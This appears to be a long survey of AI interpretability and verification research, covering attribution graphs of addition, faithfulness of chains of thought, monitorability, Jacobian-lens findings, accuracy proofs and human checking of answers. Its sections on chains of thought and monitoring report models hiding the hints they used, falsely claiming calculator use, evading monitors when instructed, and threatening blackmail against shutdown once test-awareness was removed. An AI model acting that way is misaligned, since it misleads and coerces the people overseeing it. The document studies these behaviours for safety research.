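A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number contributes separately to the feature's input, so the inputs for these two pairs have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. So no feature can detect a sum in a single step, and the same limit applies to the model's own neurons. This partly explains why training produced these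 steps and not others, since it rules out the most direct method.

Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers have found evidence that language models use something like the Clock, the procedure that adds angles on circles. They regard that account as largely compatible with their own, because a feature that repeats every ten numbers can also be described as a position on a circle. But some of their features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, can't be described simply in terms of circles.

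### Changing the model's features

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, setting each feature to the negative of its original value.

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | The model answers 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | The model answers 91 |
| Approximate sizes of the two numbers | The size path weakens, and the last-digit path is unaffected |
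| The combination of 6 and 9 | The answer spreads over a range of about five numbers |

The 98 looks as if the model added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answers 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

The answer of 98 is consistent with carrying, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Better evidence against carrying is that suppressing either last digit leaves most of the size path intact, including the feature for sums near 92. If the model used column addition, the tens digit would depend on the ones. A better test would replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2. The model should then answer 83 if it carries, because 1 + 2 leaves nothing to carry, or 93 if it uses two separate paths.

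The combination feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the model has to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and the model correctly predicts 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The graph for 36 + 59 therefore helps to explain outputs on inputs quite different from that sum.

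Suppressing a feature shows that it matters. Activation patching, which swaps activations between runs and is also used to test causal abstraction, can show what the feature represents. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains features for Texas, though the prompt doesn't mention Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features and activated the California features they had found in a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which it should not have done if it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

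### A valid account that isn't faithful

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model produced 95 in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same features involved. The mismatch between the model's account and its graph therefore isn't caused by a difference in wording between the two prompts.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch between the model's method and its explanation to how it learned each skill. The model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe how people add on paper. Training taught it to add by adjusting its parameters until its answers were right, and nothing in training required its method to match its explanation.

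The model's account justifies the answer 95 as well as a teacher's would. It fails as a mechanistic explanation because anyone who relied on it would make wrong predictions about interventions. For instance, they would expect a change to the last digits to affect the tens digit through the carried 1. The case resembles that of the program that counted nodes and attached a valid odd cycle, except that the language model's output also presents the attached steps as the ones the model took.

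### Chains of thought

Unlike this account, a chain of thought comes before the answer, so the answer can depend on it. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows that it really computed the root of 64. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out one that their method missed.

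In the third example, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph shows that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. The real cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a checker that computes it would reject this step. But if the user had suggested 3.776, working backwards would have given the right cosine, and the step would have passed without being any more faithful.

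Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues also varied the answer the user suggested. In the cosine example, the chain of thought ended at whatever the user suggested, but in the square-root example the model always found the right root. They couldn't explain why the model used the hint at all, because their method doesn't trace how attention patterns form.

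Varying the hint requires access only to the model's outputs, and most research on faithful reasoning uses tests of this kind. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects from the MMLU dataset. When a hint influenced its answer, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, described that influence 59% of the time. A DeepSeek model without this training did so 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) also compared answers to questions with and without a hint, and found that reasoning models often use hints they don't mention.

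Chua and Evans present evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful. This would make sense if people rate an answer lower when it admits to following a hint.

An overall rate of acknowledging hints can hide large differences between types of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that used only harmful hints would have made the model's reasoning look almost completely faithful.

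Planted hints are also unusual, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports each with a different argument. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. Each argument might look reasonable, but something other than the lengths probably decided the answers. Models trained to reason did this less often, but still did it.

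Other researchers change the chain of thought. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes, and models could still reach the right answer. In those cases the answer didn't depend on the part the researchers removed or altered. The paper also cites Parcalabescu and Frank's point that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside.

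Suppose a model writes that it chose B because the user's professor favoured B, and it chooses C when that remark is missing. The test confirms that the answer depended on the remark, which is part of an input–output explanation, but it doesn't show how the remark changed the answer. The score also doesn't measure how often a model cites a remark that had no influence. A model that cited the professor for every answer would score 100%, because the test counts only the cases where the remark influenced the answer.

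### Monitoring reasoning in 2026

A chain of thought can be useful for safety without fully describing the computation. To detect sabotage, a monitor needs the text to mention it, but not to explain how the model adds. Researchers call this property monitorability. *Lie to Me* cites work that distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, since a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out a key factor.

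OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, based mainly on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. It also reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI researchers had co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

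Astra also uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people can't read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

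### Internal values that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic later found that models can report on some of their internal values. What models write about themselves may therefore have more to do with their internal computations than the addition case might suggest. The researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to write it, now or later.

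If h is the list of internal values at some layer and z the values at the last layer, the lens uses the matrix

J = average of ∂z/∂h.

Each entry measures how much a small change in one value of h changes one value of z, at the same token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average over many positions in 1,000 texts, so that the lens picks out what a pattern generally leads the model to write rather than its effect in one sentence. Applying J to the internal values and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the space of patterns that the lens can read.

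Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the experiments. In one, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In another, they asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

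The model can report these patterns partly because the lens finds patterns by their effect on words. The spider experiment is stronger evidence, because the change affects a later step of the reasoning. Replacing "France" with "China" likewise changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several computations use the same pattern.

Anthropic estimates that the J-space accounts for under 10% of the model's activity and can hold a few dozen concepts. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish pattern with the French one. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Naming the language and writing in it depended on different internal values.

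Something similar could explain the model's account of 36 + 59. When researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". These are the results of steps, and they don't show how the model squared 3. A model might be able to report such results without having access to the paths that produced them, and so describe the method taught in schools instead. One could test this by using the lens while a model adds 36 and 59 and checking whether "near 92" or "ends in 5" appears in any form. The basic lens might miss them even if the model could report them, because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

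The J-space can also reveal reasons that a model doesn't write down. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and finds material it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. It never does, but the lens shows "fake" and "fictional" while the model is still reading the emails. When researchers removed the patterns related to being tested, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. A record of the original test would show only passes, not that the good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test.

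### Whether such explanations can scale

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only a small part of the model's mechanisms. Each graph covers one output token on one prompt. Even after pruning, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Some failures come from holding attention fixed. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The graph traces this mostly to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. That step happens in the attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. Other failures come from error terms. When the model refused a harmful request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error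 terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the reason for the refusal.

The replacement model may also work differently from the original. One layer after an intervention, its predicted changes are fairly similar to the real ones (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grow over later layers. The graph can also miss steps because its features contribute to many layers. In a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version shows a much shorter path. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model contains the longer chain, their simpler graph isn't faithful to that model.

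Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in a 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that we should expect difficulties like these. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather or the mind, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a mechanism short enough for a person to understand. They argue that years of work on mechanistic interpretability have produced little of practical use. They recommend starting at a higher level, with patterns spread across many neurons, and going into detail only where it helps.

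The addition case gives some support to each side. A few kinds of feature account for much of what the model does across 10,000 sums, so the explanation is far shorter than a list of parameters. But although addition has exact rules, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features until they could plot every case. They expect labels to be less reliable for behaviour such as refusing requests, where nobody can list all the inputs. Even when they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the same simple word, "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

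The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook had argued the opposite in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). In their view, explaining separate pieces of a model's behaviour doesn't show how the system works as a whole, which people need to understand to judge its safety. They recommend the strategies that biologists use to discover mechanisms, in which many studies at different levels constrain one another. Biologists have explained much about cells, which are also complex, without a short description of everything a cell does. But biologists have had much longer to study cells, and developers replace their models every few months.

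The two positions are closer on method than the papers' titles suggest. As Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer, the Jacobian lens starts from a high-level property, whether a model can put something into words. But the experiments that followed changed internal values and traced the effects, as a mechanistic explanation requires.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was led by Neel Nanda, who had earlier reverse-engineered the network that adds modulo 113. The team announced that year that it was moving away from seeking a nearly complete understanding of models. It would instead choose practical safety problems, try the simplest methods first and measure whether they help. Earlier in the year it had given sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after finding that linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal values, did better at detecting harmful requests.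 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that full understanding was still worth pursuing, and pointed to progress in finding simpler circuits, including in networks trained to have very few connections.

A probe can be useful without explaining why a model behaves as it does. If it reliably flags harmful requests, a company can block them, much as a hospital could set aside a CT image with a fail label. But the probe may rely on information that is present in the model and plays no part in its answer. Researchers need an intervention to find out whether the model uses that information, and something like a graph to find out how.

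Attribution graphs are also far from ready for certifying that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem, this would be only modest evidence that there was none. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under review are dangerous, and that an audit detects a quarter of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one. Out of 1,000 models, 975 pass, and 75 of those are dangerous. A pass lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 7.7%. If the audit detected 90% of the dangerous models, a pass would lower it to about 1.1%.

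## Accuracy proofs built from a model's internals

For very small networks, researchers can turn an explanation of how the network works into a proof of how accurate it is. The proof is a certificate for the whole model, and anyone with the network's parameters can check it.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) builds accuracy proofs from the internals of transformers that pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention layer, no MLP layers and 8,320 parameters. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and on average the networks answer 99.92% of lists correctly.

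That figure is exact, because there are only 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million, and a program can run a network on all of them. This brute-force check is already a proof of accuracy, but it doesn't explain why the answers are right. It also quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ lists.

### How the networks find the largest number

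The attention layer gives each number in the list a weight. On average, a number gets 3.44 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, whatever comes last in the list. On the list 20, 50, 49, 7, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight, the 49 about 23%, and the others almost none. The layer then raises each number's score in proportion to its weight, so 50 gets the highest score. The order of the list hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

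The list 49, 49, 49, 50 is a hard case. The 50 has a weight of 3.44, which narrowly exceeds the three 49s' combined weight of 3. Four 49s would outweigh it, so a network for longer lists would need a larger ratio between weights. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists.

### Shortening the proof

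Each proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's parameters and returns a number. The other is a theorem that, for any network with this architecture, the number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs.

The program can skip many lists because attention adds up one term for each number in the list, and the sum determines whether a wrong answer beats the right one. Suppose that 50 and the last number together contribute −5 to a wrong answer's lead, a 20 contributes 1 and a 30 contributes 2. With two 20s, the total is −3, and with two 30s it is −1. With one of each it is −2, halfway between. So if the network is right on both lists with a repeated number, it must also be right on the list with one of each. The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most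 three different numbers. It assumes the worst order for each, and it computes the effect of each component once instead of running the whole network every time.

To save more computation, the program can bound different components separately, but then it may combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose two components contribute 0 and about 10 for some lists, and 10 and about 0 for all others. Their sum is always about 10, but their separate minimums add up to about 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by using what they know about the network. If both components depend on the same thing, and the second depends mostly on it, the program can add the second component's average effect to the first and bound only the small remainder separately.

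| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Components bounded separately, averages moved | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Components bounded separately, averages not moved | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all and tested the method on another 604 networks for lists of other lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. The second proof in the table is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second, and its bound is another 25 points lower.

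### Whether a short proof shows understanding

A proof can be short because the accuracy bound it proves is very weak. The shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, and one of the 102 strategies proved a lower bound of only 0.0003%, when guessing would get 1.6%. So a proof's length is informative only when its bound is also reasonably tight.

Gross and colleagues measure understanding by counting how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure that the proof assumes. The last column of the table gives this count. For brute force, it is 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million lists. Proofs that leave fewer numbers unexplained tend to be shorter. This suggests a link between understanding and proof length, but the link is partly built in, because a program that can assume less has to check more cases. The network has only 8,320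 parameters, so by this count the 2-million-operation proofs leave about as much unexplained as a plain list of the parameters would.

Comparing networks under the same strategy gives better evidence. Some strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among the 151 networks, the closer this assumption is to the truth, the higher the proved accuracy tends to be. For the strategy with the clearest trend, how closely the assumption holds accounts for 41% of the variation in proved accuracy.

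These proofs avoid a weakness of causal abstraction, which is that a flexible enough map can match almost any algorithm to a network. The theorem covers every network with the architecture, so a mistaken account of the model can't produce a false bound. A short proof reaches a high bound only if the parameters have the structure it relies on. A low bound is harder to interpret, because the account may be wrong or the arithmetic may be too conservative.

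The accuracy proof covers lists that nobody has tried, while an output-level check covers only one list. The proof also gives a reason that holds for all the lists it resolves, which is that the largest number gets enough attention to outweigh the rest. It supports claims about interventions on the network too, since someone can change the parameters and rerun the program to get a new bound. However, the 95.3% proof leaves 4.7% of lists unresolved, and the networks answer about 98% of those correctly.

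Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism with standard interpretability methods before they wrote the proofs, and they acknowledge that the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights. They also couldn't do much to shorten the part about copying, partly because they don't know how the network implements it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations that researchers have found by other means, with the tightness of the bound measuring accuracy and the length of the proof measuring simplicity.

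### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. An account of a mechanism leaves out many small effects, and a proof must allow for the worst possible combination of them.

Suppose each unit in a layer adds 100 inputs, each too high or too low by 0.01. If the signs of the errors are random, they mostly cancel and the total error is typically about 0.1. If the signs are all the same, the total error is 1. The worst case is ten times the typical one after one such layer, and could be 10,000 times after four. In the list networks, approximating the product of several matrices caused little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix before multiplying, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

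The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund the project, concluded that proofs are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the problem to the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate if one knows of no pattern. ARC proposes to treat networks in the same way, by assuming that effects are unrelated unless someone points out a connection, and calls the result a heuristic explanation. A draft by Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, applies this to the list network, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. But an estimate can be wrong, and may have to be revised if someone discovers a new pattern.

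ARC also proposes a way to score such explanations, in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Its example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs, which outputs "true" on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, that is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR costs 1 bit and makes "true" a 3-in-4 chance each time, which leaves

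256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits.

Half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, so the last gate always computes "P or not P". Confirming this gate by gate takes 23 bits in all, and nothing surprising remains. Under this scoring, a lookup table is an acceptable explanation of a network if no other explanation has a lower total.

### Estimating behaviour from the parameters

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has judged its methods by whether they estimate a network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs, for the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing the internals could help. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ tries. Someone who knew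 the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million tries in total, and multiply them.

ARC intends its estimators to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that a network's outputs on untested inputs resemble its outputs on tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, an estimator based on sampling would put the average output near 1. A mechanistic estimator with a starting guess of 0 would count those 100 outputs but keep its guess of 0 for all other inputs, unless the network's structure gave it a reason to change that guess.

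That reason would come from advice about the network's structure. Simply stating the average output would be cheating, so ARC requires that the advice also help answer randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC does not require that people can read the advice or that the estimator can verify it, so the advice could be an explanation in ARC's sense without being a certificate.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carry out the plan for networks with random parameters. For example, suppose a single unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, the sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5, and a standard formula gives the unit's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.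 Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.03.

In later layers, the values are no longer independent or exactly bell-curved. The method therefore passes statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. They include the averages, the covariances and measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the network. The proof assumes simpler units than the one above, but they tested the method on units like the one above. With four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

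The advantage is greatest for rare outputs. An event with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear in 10,000 samples. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method can sometimes estimate such a probability to within 30%, using about as much computation as 10,000 samples require. This would matter for dormant triggers that tests on sampled data miss, but those occur in trained networks, and the method relies on random parameters. Training can make particular high-order patterns important, and the method would drop them.

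In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described experiments on trained language models with one to four layers, in which methods that used the models' internals estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than simple sampling did.

However, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) methods can fail even on tiny trained networks. *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, describes networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. But ARC could explain the smallest, which has ten parameters and handles lists of two. For some inputs, this network effectively compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so it goes wrong only when the two numbers are nearly tied. From the parameters alone, ARC estimated one error in about 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. The explanation therefore covers the network's mistakes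 as well as its right answers.

The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers also tried hard to understand one with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They identified what several of its 16 internal units compute, such as the largest number so far, and used the idea to build a more accurate network by hand. But they couldn't use what they had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy well, so they consider their explanation incomplete. Their findings about those units are still explanatory by Woodward's standard, because they support predictions about the effects of changing the units.

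What anyone can learn from a finished network may also be limited. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's parameters this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training creates it, but has not yet fully solved any non-trivial problem of this kind.

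### Certificates for the blocks of a language model

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) attaches certificates to parts of full language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. BlockCert rebuilds a block in a standard format and runs both versions on the same prompts. The certificate records how closely they agree, along with digital fingerprints of the files. A checker can confirm that the files are unchanged and that a new run gives the same figures.

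The main measure is activation coverage, the share of tokens for which the two outputs differ by no more than a small threshold, such as 0.01. Andric typically certifies a block if its coverage is at least 94% and replacing it leaves the model's predictions almost unchanged on tokens that make up at least 90% of the model's total loss. In TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, average coverage ranged from 94.5% to about 100%. Replacing every block changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.00006, leaving it at 253.16. Blocks from GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-3B also passed.

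The agreement is unsurprising, because Andric copied each block's parameters into the new format. BlockCert could in principle certify simplified blocks, but Andric simplified none in these experiments, and the errors come only from numerical differences between two programs. The certificates show that the copying worked, but the copy is as hard to understand as the original, and Andric acknowledges that the parameters still have to be interpreted.

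The TinyLlama evidence is also limited to four short prompts totalling 90 tokens and another ten totalling 251. Andric describes the certificates as "replayable, hash-tied empirical summaries", not as guarantees for future inputs. He also proves a general theorem in Lean that bounds the whole model's error, given the largest error in each block and how much later blocks can amplify it. But his upper limits on amplification are in the hundreds of thousands for each block he analysed. With a limit of 200,000, an error of 0.002 could grow to 400 in one block, and the next block could amplify it again. The resulting bound is many orders of magnitude above the largest difference he observed, about 2.13. The problem of worst-case errors therefore recurs in a model more than 100,000 times larger than the list networks.

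BlockCert can also certify an edit to a model. When Andric reduced the output of one MLP layer in TinyLlama to about a third, the model refused three of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered the harmless ones. It refused two when the output was cut to a quarter and four when the output was removed. These are interventions, so they give some evidence that the layer affects refusals. The certificate makes the measurement repeatable but doesn't explain how the layer has this effect.

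### A layer that is correct at every size

Another approach is to design a component so that a proof about it is possible. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) builds an attention layer for questions that require chaining facts together. Suppose that, in a text, Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Cara's father. To decide whether Ann is Cara's ancestor, the layer searches for a person who links them, and finds Ben. It runs repeatedly, so it can join short chains into longer ones.

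Ordinary attention spreads its weight over all the candidates, so the right one can become hard to pick out as their number grows. Mohsenvand's layer keeps only the best candidates and a count of how many are tied. It passes on yes-or-no results from comparing such counts, so small numerical errors don't build up between rounds. A trained layer therefore amounts to a finite table, even though it can process texts of any length.

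Mohsenvand attached such layers to a language model with 7 billion parameters, which reads the individual sentences, and trained the layers on texts of at most 16 family statements. He reports that, for all 23 layers that learned the task, two finite checks on the parameters prove that the layer is correct for texts of any size. Lean has also checked the proofs for nine of these layers. The proofs assume that the statements contain no cycles, such as a person who is their own ancestor. They don't cover whether the language model reads the sentences correctly. If it read the first sentence as saying that Ben is Ann's parent, a proven layer would reason correctly from that false fact.

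The paper's accuracy figures are measurements. On texts of 1,000 statements, the combined system answered every ancestor question correctly in all six training runs, while the language model's accuracy on its own fell to 44%. In a separate task, finding the item with the highest priority, a layer trained on at most 16 items was right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384 items. These results are strong evidence of accuracy at the sizes tested, but they don't prove it for larger ones.

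The proofs for the family layers use the layers' parameters, so they can explain why a layer that succeeds on short texts also succeeds on long ones. Someone would still have to read a layer's table to find out which computation it performs.

Results on CLUTRR, a benchmark of family stories written by people, show how much the reading step matters. Mohsenvand's layer was right on every story with five to ten relations when it was given the relationships as a graph. When the system had to extract the relationships from the text, it was right on 64.6% of the test stories, compared with 33.3% for the language model alone.

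## A person deciding whether to accept or contest an answer

A proof about a network's parameters is little help to someone who has only the model's answer and limited time. They may have to decide whether to accept the answer or, if someone else has already acted on it, whether to contest it, and these decisions call for different evidence.

### Checking a conference schedule

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts interactive proofs so that a person acts as the checker. It gives conditions for "verifiability without transparency", in which a person can decide whether to accept a claim by checking details of it, without seeing the model's internals or reconstructing how the model reached the claim.

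In the main example, a language model drafts a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before asking the model anything, the organiser lists every requirement that must hold for the claim to be true. Each session must take place when its speakers and room are available, and sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. The organiser then picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. Suppose the requirement is that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. If the records put Lee's keynote at 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel at 10:15 to 10:45, the check fails whatever the model replies.

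If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of the J requirements fails, so a random check exposes it with a probability of at least 1/J. With 20 requirements, that is 5%. The chance that a faulty schedule passes 60 independent checks, all carried out without error, is therefore at most

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

This holds however persuasive the model's argument is, because the model doesn't control the random choice or the records. It also holds for any method of making the schedule, so the organiser can't learn from 60 passes which method the model used.

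With only 20 requirements, though, the organiser could check each one once, which is a third of the work and leaves no doubt. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a list of 100. Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of exposing an error, as in another of their examples, Freivalds' test for the product of two matrices, A and B. If a model claims that the product is C, the person picks a random list t of 0s and 1s and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong in a single entry, the error shows up whenever t has a 1 in the matching position, which happens half the time. Any wrong product passes one test with a probability of at most 1/2, and five independent tests with a probability of at most 1/32.

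### When the person checking makes mistakes

The checkers in earlier sections were programs, but an organiser can misread a time. Suppose that a person carries out each check correctly with a probability of at least c, and that a check carried out correctly passes a false claim with a probability of at most q. Then a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

This allows for the worst case, in which every check done incorrectly passes. For the schedule with 20 requirements, q is 0.95. If the organiser gets 90% of checks right, the upper bound on the chance that one check misses a fault rises from 0.95 to 0.955. After 60 checks, the chance of missing a fault is up to 6.3%, and six more checks bring it back below 5%.

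Mistakes do much more harm when the schedule is correct, because one failed check is enough to reject it. In the worst case, every mistake makes a check fail, so an organiser who gets each check right 90% of the time would pass a correct schedule through 60 checks only about 0.2% of the time (0.9⁶⁰). To guarantee that a correct schedule passes nine times out of ten, the organiser would have to get about 99.8% of checks right, and the model would have to supply the right records every time. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the schedule has a conflict.

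In a longer review, a person therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Splitting a review into small checks can still be worthwhile if the small checks are much easier to get right. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person checking the product of two 20-by-20 matrices, who should accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and reject a correct one at most 10% of the time. They calculate that a person who runs Freivalds' test five times meets both targets, accepting 3.3% of wrong products and rejecting 8.9% of correct ones. A person who does the full multiplication is more likely to slip and accepts 6.2% of wrong products, which misses the first target. These figures depend on how demanding each task is assumed to be, and if the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it meets both targets too.

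The simulations used one language model to question another, with no human subjects, so the human error rates are still unknown. On a set of difficult science questions, 93.5% of the answers that one questioner accepted without revision were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. With the same pair of models on a harder set, the questioner accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers without revision and only 25% of the right ones. The questioner chose its own questions and followed no prescribed checks, so the guarantee didn't apply.

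### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Other researchers have tested people, usually by giving them an AI's recommendation with or without an explanation. Fok and Weld review these studies in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) and argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the recommendation. Their standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

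They list 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanation didn't help people verify the answer in 24 of these and did in the other five. Most of the explanations in the 24 showed which features or words had influenced the AI, on tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. A person and an AI working together outperformed either one alone in only three of the 24, and in those three the team also did so when people saw just the recommendation and a confidence score. In the five results where the explanation helped people verify the answer, the team always outperformed both the person and the AI alone.

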